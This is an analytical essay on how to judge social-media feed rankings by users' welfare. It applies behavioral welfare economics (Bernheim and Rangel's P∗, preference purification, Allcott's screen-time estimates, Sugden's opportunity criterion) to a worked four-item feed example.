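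Suppose that in the evening a user would have to be paid $2 to give up an hour of the feed, but a day ahead would pay $1 to avoid it. If both choices count, CV-A is $2 and CV-B is −$1.

| Payment to the user when the hour is removed | Evening | Day ahead | Under P∗ | Long-run criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Accepts | Accepts | Gain | Gain of $4 |
| $1 | Refuses | Accepts | Undecided | Gain of $2 |
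| Nothing | Refuses | Accepts | Undecided | Gain of $1 |
| User pays $0.50 | Refuses | Accepts | Undecided | Gain of $0.50 |
| User pays $2 | Refuses | Refuses | Loss | Loss of $1 |

The long-run criterion ignores the evening choice and values removal at exactly $1, so it gives a definite answer in every row. An evaluator who instead ignored the day-ahead choice would get an equally exact answer, that removal costs the user $2. The value of removal therefore differs by $3, the width of the interval, depending on which choice the evaluator ignores.

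The interval for a change of layout alone always includes zero. Removing an hour changes the options, so its interval can exclude zero. If the user, asked a day ahead, had wanted $0.50 to give up the hour, the interval would run from $0.50 to $2, and removing the hour without payment would be an unambiguous loss.

The bounds for separate changes also don't necessarily add up to the bounds for making those changes together. A designer who plans to cap sessions and remove a category of videos should therefore value the two changes together.

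We can compute such intervals for an average participant from the 2020 estimates, if we again leave habits aside. Removing the last *h* hours of daily use costs the person ½ × 2.68 × *h*² dollars as judged in the moment, and 1.09 × *h* dollars less than that as judged in advance.

| Daily use removed | CV-B, from advance preferences | CV-A, from preferences in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | −$0.14 | $0.04 |
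| 24 minutes | −$0.22 | $0.22 |
| 60 minutes | $0.25 | $1.34 |

Removing 10 minutes a day is a good bet even for someone who can't decide between the perspectives, because it costs the user at most 4 cents and may be worth 14. Removing a full hour without compensation is a loss from either perspective, because it takes away time that people wanted even in advance. These figures are averages, however, and a cap would cut into wanted time for participants who had hardly any unwanted use.

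### Discounting minutes

A platform could use the experiment's result to discount minutes when it treats them as a measure of value. If 31 percent of use is unwanted, the long-run criterion supports counting 153 minutes as about 105 wanted ones. This could help a company that weighs viewing time against other goals, such as subscription revenue or the number of people who return each week.

But if every minute of viewing counts as 0.69 of a minute, the feed that produces the most minutes still scores highest. A discount has to vary to affect a design, and this one varied only moderately between apps. The limits people set would have cut Facebook use by about 29 percent, YouTube by 35, Instagram by 25 and browsers by 23.

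An average is also the wrong figure for judging a new feature, because the feature adds minutes on top of current use. If it adds them only by increasing temptation, those minutes have negative value under the long-run criterion, and counting them at 69 percent would treat harm as a benefit. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues distinguish such addictive features, which make people want to restrict their future use, from engaging ones, which make people want to allow more. They call for research on how to tell the two apart.

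A platform could adapt their experiment to test whether autoplay adds temptation. It could turn autoplay on for a random half of its users and off for the rest, then offer time limits to a random half of each group. Suppose the limits cut viewing by 30 minutes a day with autoplay and by 20 minutes without it. If autoplay doesn't change how strongly people respond to a price on their time, the difference means autoplay adds temptation. The 2020 study measured the effect of limits to within about 4 minutes either way, so detecting smaller differences would take many more people, which a large platform has.

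These results don't give a score for individual items. Phone Dashboard recorded which app was open but not what people saw in it, so the data can't show whether the unwanted minutes went to clips or to friends' updates. Applying the same discount to all four items in the example would not change the evening order, with the clip first.

Some research now works with smaller units, such as single sessions. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) uses context and data from wearable sensors to try to predict which social media sessions people will regret. A platform could use such predictions to decide when to suggest a break. But one session can contain a friend's update and thirty clips, and regret about the whole session doesn't show which of them the feed should have left out.

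## The objection that there is no true preference to recover

The long-run criterion treats the preferences people hold in advance as the right ones, and Anwar and colleagues' recommender treats enrichment as what users really value. Both are forms of preference purification, which reconstructs the preferences a person would act on if free of error or bias and judges outcomes by them. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue that when choices conflict, there may be no such preferences to reconstruct.

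### The inner rational agent

They criticize purification as a way of defining and measuring welfare, and leave aside whether governments should be paternalistic. They begin with Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who argue for nudging people toward the choices that are best for them. In Sunstein and Thaler's best-known example, a cafeteria director knows that customers tend to take whatever is most prominent on the counter. Sunstein and Thaler advise the director to arrange the food so that customers end up better off by their own judgment. They identify that judgment with what customers would choose with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. A designer deciding what autoplay should play next is in much the same position.

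The advice works only if those ideal choices don't depend on the display. If a perfectly attentive customer would still take cake when the cake is in front and fruit when the fruit is in front, the director learns nothing from those choices about where to put the cake. Infante and colleagues find that advocates of purification assume this consistency without defending it. These advocates in effect picture an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, trapped in a psychological shell that gives it poor information and botches its decisions.

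Psychology offers little support for the idea of an inner agent with consistent preferences. Infante and colleagues adopt the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's point that consistent choices need a psychological explanation just as much as inconsistent ones do. His distinction between a fast, automatic System 1 and a slow, reflective System 2 doesn't show that such an agent exists either. The slow system evolved later and seems mainly to help when the fast one runs into difficulty, so we can't assume that it has a full set of consistent preferences.

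They also offer a thought experiment about Joe, an ordinary customer who chooses cake or fruit depending on which is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, Gandhi's self-control and a memory of every published fact. He knows exactly how the fruit would affect his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If he could reason from these facts to the conclusion that one was better, he would choose it wherever it was displayed. But nobody has shown that there is always a correct rate for trading health against enjoyment. If there is none here, SuperReasoner can follow the same pull Joe feels toward the more prominent item without making an error in reasoning.

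Insisting that a rational person must rank everything wouldn't help the director. SuperReasoner would then have to invent a preference between cake and fruit, and a preference invented by an imaginary person isn't one that Joe already has.

The user in the four-item example may be like Joe. Even with perfect self-control and full knowledge of how tired they will be tomorrow, they might find that nothing settles how much amusement is worth how much understanding. They could then choose the clip when autoplay cues it and the article when they see a plain list, without making a mistake either time.

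Choosing in advance doesn't necessarily reveal an inner agent. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which Read and van Leeuwen let workers pick a free snack for delivery a week later. For the same delivery time, workers were more likely to pick something unhealthy if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, than if they chose after lunch. A user's queue for tomorrow evening might depend on whether they fill it at breakfast or at eleven at night. Both queues are advance choices, so the long-run criterion gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

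Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If energy suppliers sell the same product at different prices, a customer who picks a more expensive tariff makes a mistake by a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's tastes. A user who sits through advertisements to watch a video that the same app offers without them makes a similar mistake, but there is no standard independent of taste for comparing a clip with an article.

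### Which feed proposals assume an inner agent

The objection applies most directly to methods that fit a model of biased choice and then remove the bias. Infante and colleagues discuss one such method, which Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker proposed for a doctor who must treat an unconscious patient and has only the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. The method fits a model in which people distort probabilities, corrects the distortion and bases the treatment on the preferences that remain. But people in experiments on such choices have just been told the correct probabilities and could repeat them if asked. They choose as if they held false beliefs, but this doesn't show that they actually hold them.

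Allcott and colleagues' estimate of unwanted screen time has the same structure, since they fit a temptation term of $1.09 an hour and then set it to zero. Anwar and colleagues' method does too, since they estimate how much weight users give to enrichment and then value items as if that weight were 1. Either model might predict behavior well, but a good fit wouldn't show that the adjusted preferences are what the person really wants.

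Kleinberg and colleagues' two-self model explicitly includes an inner agent. Infante and colleagues think such models may suit drug users who repeatedly try and fail to quit, but are more skeptical about applying them to everyday inconsistency. On that view, the reflective self is easier to defend for someone who has deleted an app five times than for someone who just watches more in the evening than in the morning.

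Designers who still need a score for every item can use what Infante and colleagues call regularization. An economist's model of unemployment may assume that every job seeker has one home, so the economist has to assign an address to people who have two homes or none. The economist wouldn't claim that the assigned address is their real home. A platform could likewise compute enrichment scores, but its designers would have to defend them as a reasonable simplification and couldn't tell users that the feed gives them what they truly want.

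### Whether the objection reaches P∗

Infante and colleagues describe Bernheim and Rangel's approach as similar to purification. When the evaluator counts every choice, using P∗ doesn't require assuming that anyone has hidden preferences, and they complain only that it is "rather unhelpful". They object more to the next step, where the evaluator deletes suspect choices and looks for consistency in the rest.

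In his 2021 reply, Bernheim treats the existence of a true preference as something to check. Once the evaluator removes the mistakes, P∗ applies whether or not the remaining choices satisfy the Weak Axiom. In the four-item example, the user's choices between the article and the friend's update conflict even without the autoplay choices, so this user has no true preference between them. Bernheim also defends the usefulness of incomplete rankings and reports that Sugden has expressed regret for repeating the "unhelpful" remark in a later book. Sugden (2021) still maintains that most behavioral welfare economics relies on an inner rational agent.

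P∗ may fit the critics' own account of psychology well. Thoma (2021), in *On the possibility of an anti-paternalist behavioural welfare economics*, suggests that welfare depends on what people want from their options, such as that a snack be cheap, healthy and tasty. People combine these desires only when they have to choose, and the desires may be too vague to fix one correct set of weights. Unless there is clear evidence of a mistake, each choice then shows one acceptable way of weighing them. If *x* P∗ *y*, we know of no acceptable weighing that has led the person to choose *y* over *x*.

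Anwar and colleagues would take the ranking that gives enrichment full weight as what the user values. With the enrichment and temptation scores that reproduced the four-item rankings, this puts the article first. If the weights from all three settings are acceptable, as Thoma's account allows, the only ranking they have in common is the clip above the outrage post.

The inner-agent objection therefore doesn't rule out P∗ when the evaluator counts every choice or excludes only those based on factual errors. But it counts against a designer who excludes autoplay choices on the grounds that a fully rational person wouldn't have made them.

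### Purification without an inner agent

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, denies that it needs an inner agent. His example is a woman who cares about her health, goes on sugar binges and regrets them immediately. He argues that we can work out from her other attitudes that she would prefer fruit if she were rational, without supposing that a hidden part of her mind has already ranked fruit above cake. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) replied in *‘On the Econ within’* that the example makes sense only if we assume such an agent.

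Beck (2022), in *The econ within or the econ above*, tries to resolve the deadlock by defining purified preferences without reference to any mental process. They are the preferences a person would have if their attitudes fitted together properly and otherwise stayed as close as possible to their current ones. For attitudes to fit together, among other things, someone who intends an end must also intend any step they believe is both necessary for it and up to them.

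Suppose a user intends to be asleep by midnight, believes that this means closing the app at 11:30, knows they can close it, but intends to keep watching. We can remove the clash between these attitudes with one change, either by replacing the intention to keep watching with an intention to stop or by dropping the intention to be asleep by midnight. The definition alone therefore doesn't determine this user's purified preference.

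Beck breaks such ties with common knowledge about what is good for people, for example that sleep usually is. He can do this because he treats preferences as evidence about welfare, not as what welfare consists of. But if a user's attitudes are coherent and they prefer clips to sleep, that preference is normally stronger evidence than common knowledge.

A platform could use this limited form of purification when users have told it their plans. It would need to know their intentions and beliefs, which clicks don't record. It would also have nothing to correct for a user who has no plan and finds clips and articles appealing in different moods. Beck also concedes that the preference being recovered can change. Eating another slice of cake may cement a person's preference for cake and so remove the inconsistency. By the same logic, a feed could make its users' attitudes coherent by keeping them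 up until they gave up their plan to stop at midnight.

### Comparing the contexts with one another

In *The view from Manywhere*, Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023) accept the inner-agent objection but still see a problem when people don't know what is influencing them. They describe a person as a collection of selves, one for each context. None of these selves has final authority, but each should be able to imagine how the others would choose.

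Lecouteux and Mitrouchev's formal account sorts the properties of a choice by whether they influence the person, whether the person knows about them, and whether they are relevant, meaning they bear on which option is better for the person. A context property influences the choice without being relevant, as autoplay's countdown might for a feed user. A video's length might be relevant but not influence the choice, because the user doesn't know it. Their criterion, which they call self-determination, is that a situation improves when people become aware of more of the contexts in which they might have faced the same choice.

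Under this criterion, a feed that reminded users at eleven at night of what they had queued the day before would be better than the same feed without the reminder. A platform could apply the criterion fairly easily, because A/B tests show which features influence choices on average and surveys can show whether users know about those features. However, the criterion is a test of disclosures and does not rank the four items. Someone also has to decide which properties are relevant. In the formal account the theorist decides, although Lecouteux and Mitrouchev object to theorists who impose their own judgments on people.

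### The missing theory in recommender research

Beck has since applied the debate to recommender systems. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) start from the field's usual account, that a system estimates users' preferences and uses them to recommend good items. They point out that this is a moral justification as well as a technical description. On this account, recommenders are judged by their effects on welfare, and welfare is measured by how well people's preferences are satisfied.

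Khosrowi and Beck call this justification "severely undertheorized and defective". It works only if the choices recorded in logs show what people prefer, and if satisfying those preferences does people good. In their view, the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related. Most research therefore lacks a theory of welfare-relevant preferences, the ones whose satisfaction makes a person better off, and relies on economic ideas that behavioral science and philosophy have since undermined. They also challenge the assumption that recommenders hold genuine information about such preferences on several connected grounds, including self-fulfilling prediction and feedback loops.

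The criticism seems fair for work that calls a table of watch times and likes a matrix of revealed preferences. It is less accurate for Kleinberg and colleagues or Anwar and colleagues, who say explicitly which preferences they think matter. But their models assume, without showing, that the reflective or enriching side of a person has authority, so they don't fully answer Khosrowi and Beck.

Khosrowi and Beck outline an interdisciplinary research program to give recommender systems a coherent basis in welfare theory. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, had already called for a new field, "Preference Science", to study how AI systems change what people prefer. The two programs depend on each other, because measuring how a feed changes preferences doesn't show whether the change is good, and a theory of which preferences matter is hard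 to apply if the feed is changing them.

### Preferences that the feed helps to create

A prediction is self-fulfilling if acting on it helps to make it true. Computer scientists study a broader problem called performative prediction, in which an algorithm's predictions change the data it is later trained on. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) explains that recommenders do this because their recommendations affect users' preferences.

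Suppose a user picks a clip over an article half the time. Two platforms wrongly predict this rate, one as 60 percent and the other as 40 percent, and each fills that share of its feed with clips. Each week, the user's tendency to pick clips moves a fifth of the way toward the share of clips in the feed. After ten weeks, the user picks clips about 59 percent of the time on the first platform and 41 percent on the second. Both predictions are now right to within about one percentage point, although they contradict each other and both platforms started with the same user.

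Both systems would pass an accuracy test. Most evaluations of recommenders use such tests, and *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* cites an argument by Wagner and colleagues that feedback loops of this kind make standard metrics performative. A platform can cause the problem without planning ahead. *Estimating and Penalizing Preference Shift in Recommender Systems* (2021) warns that systems trained for long-term results have an incentive to manipulate preferences, but that even short-sighted systems can shift them in undesirable ways.

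A feed can also change the log without changing the user. If it stops showing articles in the evening, the user can pick only clips then. P∗ handles this correctly, because picking a clip when no article is available is not evidence about the pair. An engagement score that counts clicks would make the missing articles look unpopular.

Changes in taste are harder to deal with. Suppose that after a year of evening clips, the user in the four-item example both enjoys and values clips more, so the clip's enrichment and temptation scores each rise by 6. Its choice score is then 12.75 in the evening, 10.75 in the morning and 9 a day ahead, which puts it first in every setting.

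| Standard | Best items before | Best items after a year of clips |
|---|---|---|
| P∗, counting old and new choices | Article, friend's update, clip | Article, friend's update, clip |
| P∗, counting recent choices only | Article, friend's update, clip | Clip |
| Purification by enrichment score | Article (8) | Clip (9) |
| Opportunity, if all four items stay available | Does not rank items | Does not rank items |

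The result under P∗ depends on how long the platform keeps its data. If old choices count, the clip and the article remain unranked, because the user once chose the article when planning ahead. If the platform deletes logs after 90 days, the clip becomes the only optimum.

Bernheim and Rangel's framework doesn't settle whether the year-old choices should count. If a history of watching clips is an ancillary condition, they should count, and P∗ correctly reflects a conflict. But the history may have changed what watching a clip is like, as hunger changes what eating is like. The old choices would then concern a different experience, and P∗ could not be used to compare the user's life before and after.

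This problem affects purification most. If the year of watching clips had only made them more tempting, the clip's enrichment score would have stayed at 3 and the article would still have come first. But the user now also rates clips as more enriching, so under this method clips count as what they truly value. The resulting ranking is complete, but it doesn't show that the clip came third a year earlier.

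The long-run criterion has a similar weakness. Allcott and colleagues estimate that habit adds more than $3 an hour to the value people place on further use at their usual level, about three times as much as temptation does. The criterion removes only temptation, so it counts any desire a platform creates through habit as genuine.

Under Sugden's opportunity criterion, people gain when they have more options, regardless of what they choose. The criterion avoids the circularity because it doesn't use choices as evidence, but for the same reason, someone loses nothing under it if a feed trains them to ignore articles that are still available. In *Normative Economics Without the Concept of Preference*, Mitrouchev similarly objects to Sugden's defense of markets on the grounds that firms influence what people consume through advertising and framing.

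A platform can at least measure its own influence. It could give a random group of users a varied feed for three months, leave everyone else on the normal one, and then offer both groups the same choices in the same layout. If 70 percent of the normal group and 55 percent of the varied group picked a given clip, the difference in feeds would explain the 15-point gap. But the 55 percent wouldn't be a measure of true preference, because the varied group's tastes would also have been shaped by a feed that somebody designed.

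## Sugden's opportunity criterion applied to a feed

Sugden doubts that people have hidden, consistent preferences for an economist to recover, so he judges an economy by what people are able to choose, without reference to their preferences. He proposed this standard in a 2004 paper, *The opportunity criterion*, and developed it in his 2018 book *The Community of Advantage*. A feed designer who adopts it doesn't have to decide which of a user's choices to trust, because none of them count as evidence about welfare. But the standard offers little help to a designer who has to order a fixed set of items.

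### Advice to citizens

Economists usually write as if they were advising a well-meaning social planner. In *The community of advantage* (2019), an article that summarizes the book, Sugden takes a contractarian approach instead. He addresses citizens as individuals and looks for arrangements that each could accept in their own interest. This leaves no room for paternalism, because an economist can tell a planner that a policy would be good for people who don't want it, but can't tell those people that it serves their interests as they see them.

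In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, Sugden compares his role to a financial adviser's. A 30-year-old choosing a pension plan doesn't know whether they will want to spend the money on a world cruise, care in old age or a bequest to stray dogs. The adviser can still tell them that a larger pension is better, other things being equal, because it will let them do more of whatever they want by then.

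The individual opportunity criterion applies this reasoning to options in general. A person's opportunity set contains everything the person can choose, and the criterion says that more opportunity is better for that person than less. *Preferences versus opportunities* (Fumagalli 2022) quotes the book's definition, under which a set offers more opportunity than another if it contains every option in the other set plus something "that the individual might conceivably want to choose". The person doesn't have to want the extra option now, or ever choose it.

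Because Sugden addresses citizens, he declines to say what he would do about a mild nudge that would help the morbidly obese. Collins (2018), in *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage*, quotes his reply to people who ask: he is neither a benevolent autocrat nor the adviser to one. Designers often ask much the same question when they consider which clips to hide from users for their own good.

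Under Sugden's Principle of Mutual Benefit, people who have chosen to deal with one another should act so that the others can satisfy their normal expectations of the deal, as long as the others do likewise. A company that advertises its app as a way to keep up with friends and then ranks friends' updates far below clips would arguably break this rule.

### The responsible person

More options in the evening can help a user break a plan they made the day before. Sugden still counts those options as a gain because of his account of the responsible person, who identifies with their own past, present and future actions. In *Opportunity and preference learning*, his reply to a paper of the same title by the economist Christian Schubert, he explains that such people regard their future preferences as their own, even without knowing what those preferences will be and even if they would currently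 like them to be different. Accepting them just means leaving later decisions to oneself. The person may then decide on impulse or after careful thought, and may have tried to change their tastes in the meantime.

In the four-item example, the user queues the article a day ahead but watches the clip when evening comes. A responsible person would regard both decisions as their own and be glad to have been free to make each. Collins reports a similar case from the book, in which Jane resolves at New Year to drink less and later has an extra glass of wine in a restaurant. Sugden's explanation is that she changed her mind, because she weighed the same considerations twice and reached a different balance each time. This is simpler than saying she lacked self-control, as many economists would. New Year's traditions prompt people toward restraint, just as restaurants prompt them to drink.

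Sugden's account favors the acting self over the planning self. In *Paternalism and entrepreneurship*, he treats the continuing person as made up of the "Doer" selves who act at each moment, and observes that entrepreneurs do not respond to what people want as "Planners". A company that builds its feed around what users pick in the evening, and ignores what they queue, behaves as he expects firms to. Fumagalli sees no good reason to privilege the acting self, since following a plan often leaves people better off according to many theories of welfare. Sugden concedes that he may have presented the responsible person too uncritically as an ideal for everyone.

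### Why competitive markets meet the strong criterion

What one person can buy in a market depends on what others are willing to sell, so nobody can guarantee each individual a particular opportunity set. Sugden therefore has a second version of his standard, about what groups of people can achieve by trading with one another. In the book he calls it the Strong Interactive Opportunity Criterion, and he sets out the mathematics in *Characterising competitive equilibrium in terms of opportunity* (2016).

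Each person starts with some money and some goods. An acquisition *q*ᵢ lists how much of each thing person *i* gains or gives up, and the opportunity set *O*ᵢ contains the acquisitions open to that person. A combination of acquisitions is feasible for a group if the gains and losses of every good cancel out within the group. An acquisition is dominated if the person could have the same amount of everything else and more money. An economy meets the strong criterion under two conditions:

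1. Markets clear, meaning that the acquisitions people actually choose are feasible together.
2. For every group, each feasible combination is either open to all the members or dominated for at least one of them.

Every group must have the chance to make any trade that its members could carry out among themselves and might all want. A weaker version applies this condition only to the group that contains everyone.

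Sugden proves that every competitive equilibrium meets the strong criterion. Suppose each good has one market price, *p*, at which anyone can trade, and markets clear. The net value of a person's acquisition is

*v*ᵢ = Σ *p*·*q*ᵢ,

summed over all goods, with money priced at 1. In a feasible combination these values add up to zero across the group, because whatever one member gains another gives up. If every member's value is zero, each of them can make their part of the trade at market prices. If the values aren't all zero, someone's is negative. That person could get the same goods in the market and keep more money, so their part is dominated. The condition holds in both cases.

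Suppose tickets cost $3 each and Ana might sell two to Ben. If they agree on $6 for both, the market already offers each of them that trade. If they agree on $4, Ana's part is dominated because she can get $6 elsewhere, and at $7, Ben's part is dominated.

The proof does not involve preferences, so it holds even if Ana sells her tickets in the morning and wants them back at night. *How the market responds to dynamically inconsistent preferences* (McQuillin and Sugden, 2012) extends the analysis to an economy where people can store goods and their preferences change over time. Competitive markets still provide maximal opportunity, partly by letting a person's different selves trade with one another.

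The theorem also assumes that people always value having more money, and that their choices are predictable enough in total for someone to set prices that clear the market. Sugden shows that such prices exist if, among other things, total demand changes smoothly as prices change. He defends this smoothness assumption only as a plausible generalization about behavior. He also proves a partial converse. If we enlarge an economy by adding more and more copies of its members, only arrangements that come arbitrarily close to having a single price for each good keep meeting the strong criterion.

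Most feeds are not markets of this kind. They charge users nothing, so a user who dislikes the ranking can't offer more money for a different one, and a rival can't supply one without access to the platform's catalogue. Suppose a user would pay $2 a month for a feed in date order, and the platform could provide it for $1 but doesn't sell it at any price. Both might want to make this trade, and neither could get a better deal elsewhere, so the arrangement fails the strong criterion. The criterion therefore supports the user's legitimate complaint that a product is missing, but it doesn't provide a standard for judging the ranking they already have.

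### Two feeds and one catalogue

The individual criterion is easier to apply to a feed. Suppose an app shows four items in the evening order (clip, outrage post, update, article), and the company adds a second tab with the order article, update, clip, outrage post. If the original feed stays unchanged, users keep every option they had and can also open the new tab. Under the criterion, the change is therefore an improvement even if nobody uses the tab.

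Now suppose the company replaces the old order with the new one and adds no tab. Users can still search the whole catalogue. If position doesn't count as part of an option, the options are the same four items, so neither order offers more opportunity. The same would be true of any ranking, including one designed to annoy people.

We might instead take position into account, since reaching the fourth item takes more scrolling than reaching the first. An option is then an item together with the number of steps needed to reach it. The table counts one step for each place in the list and one for switching tabs, along the quickest route to the item.

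| Item | Old order | New order | Old order, new one in a second tab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Outrage post | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Friend's update | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Article | 4 | 1 | 2 |

If fewer steps are always at least as good, adding the tab is still a clear gain as long as the app keeps opening on the old feed, because the article takes fewer steps to reach and nothing takes more. If the app opens on the new feed instead, the clip takes two steps to reach rather than one, and neither arrangement contains everything the other offers.

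Replacing the old order with the new one has the same problem. The article and the update become easier to reach, while the clip and the outrage post become harder to reach. The criterion compares two opportunity sets only when one contains the other, and neither of these does.

This is true of any two orders of the same items. The positions in a list of *n* items always add up to *n*(*n* + 1)/2, so moving one item up must push at least one other down. Four items have 24 possible orders, which make 276 pairs. The criterion ranks none of these pairs, but P∗ rules out 12 of the 24 orders.

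The criterion handles changes to the catalogue only slightly better. If position doesn't count, removing the outrage post reduces opportunity, even though the user in the example chooses the clip over it in every setting. If position does count, removing the post from the old order also moves the update and the article up one position, so again neither set contains the other. Adding an item is then a clear gain only if it goes at the bottom.

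With autoplay on, continuing takes no effort and stopping takes a tap, and switching autoplay off reverses this. The criterion therefore can't rank the two settings if effort counts, and ranks them equally if it doesn't. Adding a switch that lets users decide is an improvement, provided the app otherwise works as before. Forcing a platform to remove autoplay, as the EU has threatened to do with Meta, takes an option away.

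### The item in ten-thousandth place

Treating the whole catalogue as a user's opportunity set assumes that the user could in practice choose anything in it. If a screen shows ten items and takes two seconds to scroll past, reaching the 10,000th item takes about 33 minutes. A search might find it in seconds, but only if the user knows what to look for.

Fumagalli cites Bernheim on the gap between the opportunities people have and the ones they perceive. Dold and Lewis (2023), in *A neglected topos in behavioural normative economics*, quote Sugden's definition of an opportunity as something a person "has the power to bring about, if he so chooses". Someone who has never heard of an article could come across it by scrolling, but can hardly choose to find it.

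Sugden raises a related doubt about whether people in his formal model could really have everything in their budget sets, since goods might run out if enough people chose differently. In real markets, firms deal with this by holding stock. Articles in a digital catalogue never sell out, but feed users can't see most of them, whereas shoppers can see what is on a shelf.

Sugden generally thinks that critics exaggerate the harm of large menus. He points out that later research failed to replicate a well-known experiment in which shoppers bought less jam when a tasting booth offered 24 kinds than when it offered six. Amazon and Walmart also thrive by offering enormous ranges. But Collins reports that he makes an exception for long menus of retirement or insurance plans, where people choose poorly because they have no prior preferences and little help navigating the options.

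A million videos in random order would be a menu of that kind, and the recommender helps people find their way around it. So if navigation matters to opportunity, ranking does too, which brings back the problem that different orders don't nest.

A designer could try to avoid this by counting only the items within easy reach, such as the first 50. But if two feeds each offer 50 distinct items, one contains the other only if they offer the same items, so the criterion can't rank either feed above the other. It could still rank a very repetitive feed below a varied one. Suppose one feed fills its first 50 places with versions of a single story, and another shows that story once along with 49 other items. If all the versions count as one option, the varied feed offers that option and 49 more.

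Somebody would have to decide when two items are the same option. Fumagalli argues that existing measures of variety have implausible implications, and that variety is hard to measure without using people's preferences, which Sugden wants to avoid. He quotes Sugden as recommending that economists accept that opportunity can't be measured. This may be acceptable for citizens comparing economic systems, but a ranking system needs a number to sort items by.

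### Firms that profit from inconsistency

Suppose a user pays $5 on Monday to remove clips from their feed and another $5 on Friday to get them back. They are now $10 poorer and have the feed they started with. Under Sugden's criterion, the change of mind did the user no harm, since they got what they wanted both times, though many economists would see a firm exploiting an irrational customer. But if each switch costs the company ten cents, the user can reasonably complain about the price.

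Competition is supposed to deal with that complaint. *The opportunity criterion* models rational traders who compete to profit from consumers who aren't rational, and the resulting equilibrium meets the criterion. But a feed user can't turn to a competing trader if only one company can alter the feed. Sugden supports regulation against cartels and the abuse of monopoly power, so his approach doesn't require citizens to accept this lack of competition.

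He also supports some rules against making prices needlessly complicated. Collins describes several practices these rules would target, such as advertising a low price but stocking very little at that price, or making offers that expire before the customer has time to think. The remedies keep the options open: a regulator might require a cooling-off period, or make sellers quote the price of a printer together with its cartridges. Calorie counts on menus are acceptable too, and they haven't failed if people still order the high-calorie dish.

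Users of a free feed give up mostly time. A misleading thumbnail resembles a bait offer, and a countdown to the next episode resembles an offer that is about to expire. A platform could show when the episode will end. Bernheim would use such a label to find out whether people had been making mistakes. Sugden could support it without evidence of mistakes, and would not judge it by whether people watched less.

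Stronger measures need the agreement of the people they are meant to help. Sugden thinks most consumers would admit that they don't read all the small print in insurance contracts, so they could welcome a regulator that makes the important clauses prominent. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues for fuel-economy standards on the grounds that car buyers neglect fuel costs even when a label shows them. Sugden replies that a contractarian can't use this argument unless the buyers themselves believe they neglect those costs.

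By that test, someone who wants to ban autoplay for users' benefit would first have to persuade users that it leads them to make mistakes. Participants in the Netflix experiment were too divided for their views to count as agreement.

### Users who want fewer options

Schubert (2015) argues that the responsible person is an unconvincing role model because they reject all self-constraint. Many people want to limit their own future choices, whether to avoid temptation or to become the kind of person they would like to be. Sugden's formal analysis gives no value to the opportunity to restrict one's future opportunities. A designer who followed it would have no reason to build a lock that closes the app at midnight and that users can't undo until morning.

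In his reply, Sugden accepts that some people would choose to be bound, for instance to protect themselves from addictive products, and that a contractarian has to take this into account, but he maintains that such cases are exceptional. He adds that markets can't be relied on to bind people who want it. If one firm sells a lock, another can sell a way around it, so some locks work only if the law prohibits certain voluntary transactions. For him the practical question is whether public policy should hold people to their earlier choices in this way.

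Fumagalli counters that self-constraint is far from exceptional, and the evidence on screen time supports him. In Allcott and colleagues' experiment, most people who were offered optional limits kept using them. Some of those limits were easy to extend, so this partly reflects a wish for obstacles rather than for fewer options. Still, self-constraint is clearly common among people who use feeds.

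A platform can enforce a lock on its own app more easily than a market can, but it can't stop the user from opening a different app.

Schubert proposes replacing Sugden's standard with "opportunity to learn", meaning the opportunity to try out and acquire new preferences. Sugden responds with the example of a weekly shopper choosing between a well-stocked supermarket and a niche shop that sells only a few esoteric products the shopper has never tried. He thinks most shoppers care more about getting what they want than about learning to want something new. If they do feel like experimenting, they can buy anything whose cost they are willing to pay in a market that meets his criterion.

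This is convincing for groceries but less so for feeds. Supermarket shoppers walk past things they have never bought, while a recommender mostly shows people what it predicts they will pick, which may also shape their tastes. Opportunity to learn could supplement Sugden's criterion by favoring a feed that keeps one place in ten for unfamiliar subjects over an otherwise similar feed that doesn't, but it would put too much weight on novelty if it replaced the criterion.

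### Agency and the size of the set

Other critics argue that people care about how they come to choose as well as what they can choose. Dold and Lewis use the economist Amartya Sen's distinction between opportunity freedom, which is having real options, and process freedom, which is being able to control how one chooses. More options can reduce process freedom by overwhelming people, hiding the value of the better options, or making some options look attractive only because of what surrounds them.

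Dold and Rizzo (2021), in *The limits of opportunity-only*, give list order as one such influence, since people choose the first items more often. They also describe four nested sets of options and suggest that someone who values a sense of agency might prefer the smallest set to the largest, which directly contradicts the opportunity criterion. A feed user could likewise have a million items available and little sense of having chosen what they watched.

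Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, base a similar argument on self-determination theory, Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's psychological theory that people need to feel competent, autonomous and connected to others. On this view, people need to be able to navigate their options as well as to have them. Dold and Lewis think policy should reduce the effort of dealing with badly presented information and help people develop decision-making skills, without taking a strong view about what people should want. For a feed, that might mean controls that are easy to find and a plain explanation of why each item appeared.

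Sugden agrees that a sense of agency contributes to well-being, but he regards it as something people can pursue, like health, with the opportunities they have. For example, someone might turn down a better-paid job for a more challenging one. This argument is weaker for feeds, because users can't choose a feed that gives them more control unless someone offers one.

Sugden acknowledges that his book says little about people who admit to a self-control problem and want protection from it, and that it overlooks how one person's opportunities can affect other people's sense of agency. His example is a hypermarket that opens near a small town and changes its customers' tastes, which then spread to residents who never shop there. Something similar could happen to a user who avoids outrage posts but whose friends read them and start writing their own.

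In *Self-realisation and usefulness*, Sugden (2023) also questions the psychology behind the critique. Self-determination theory describes how much control people feel they have, but that feeling can be mistaken, as it is when they use a Ouija board. A "show me less of this" button could make users feel in control even if it did nothing, so a platform that measured agency with surveys would also need to test whether its controls worked.

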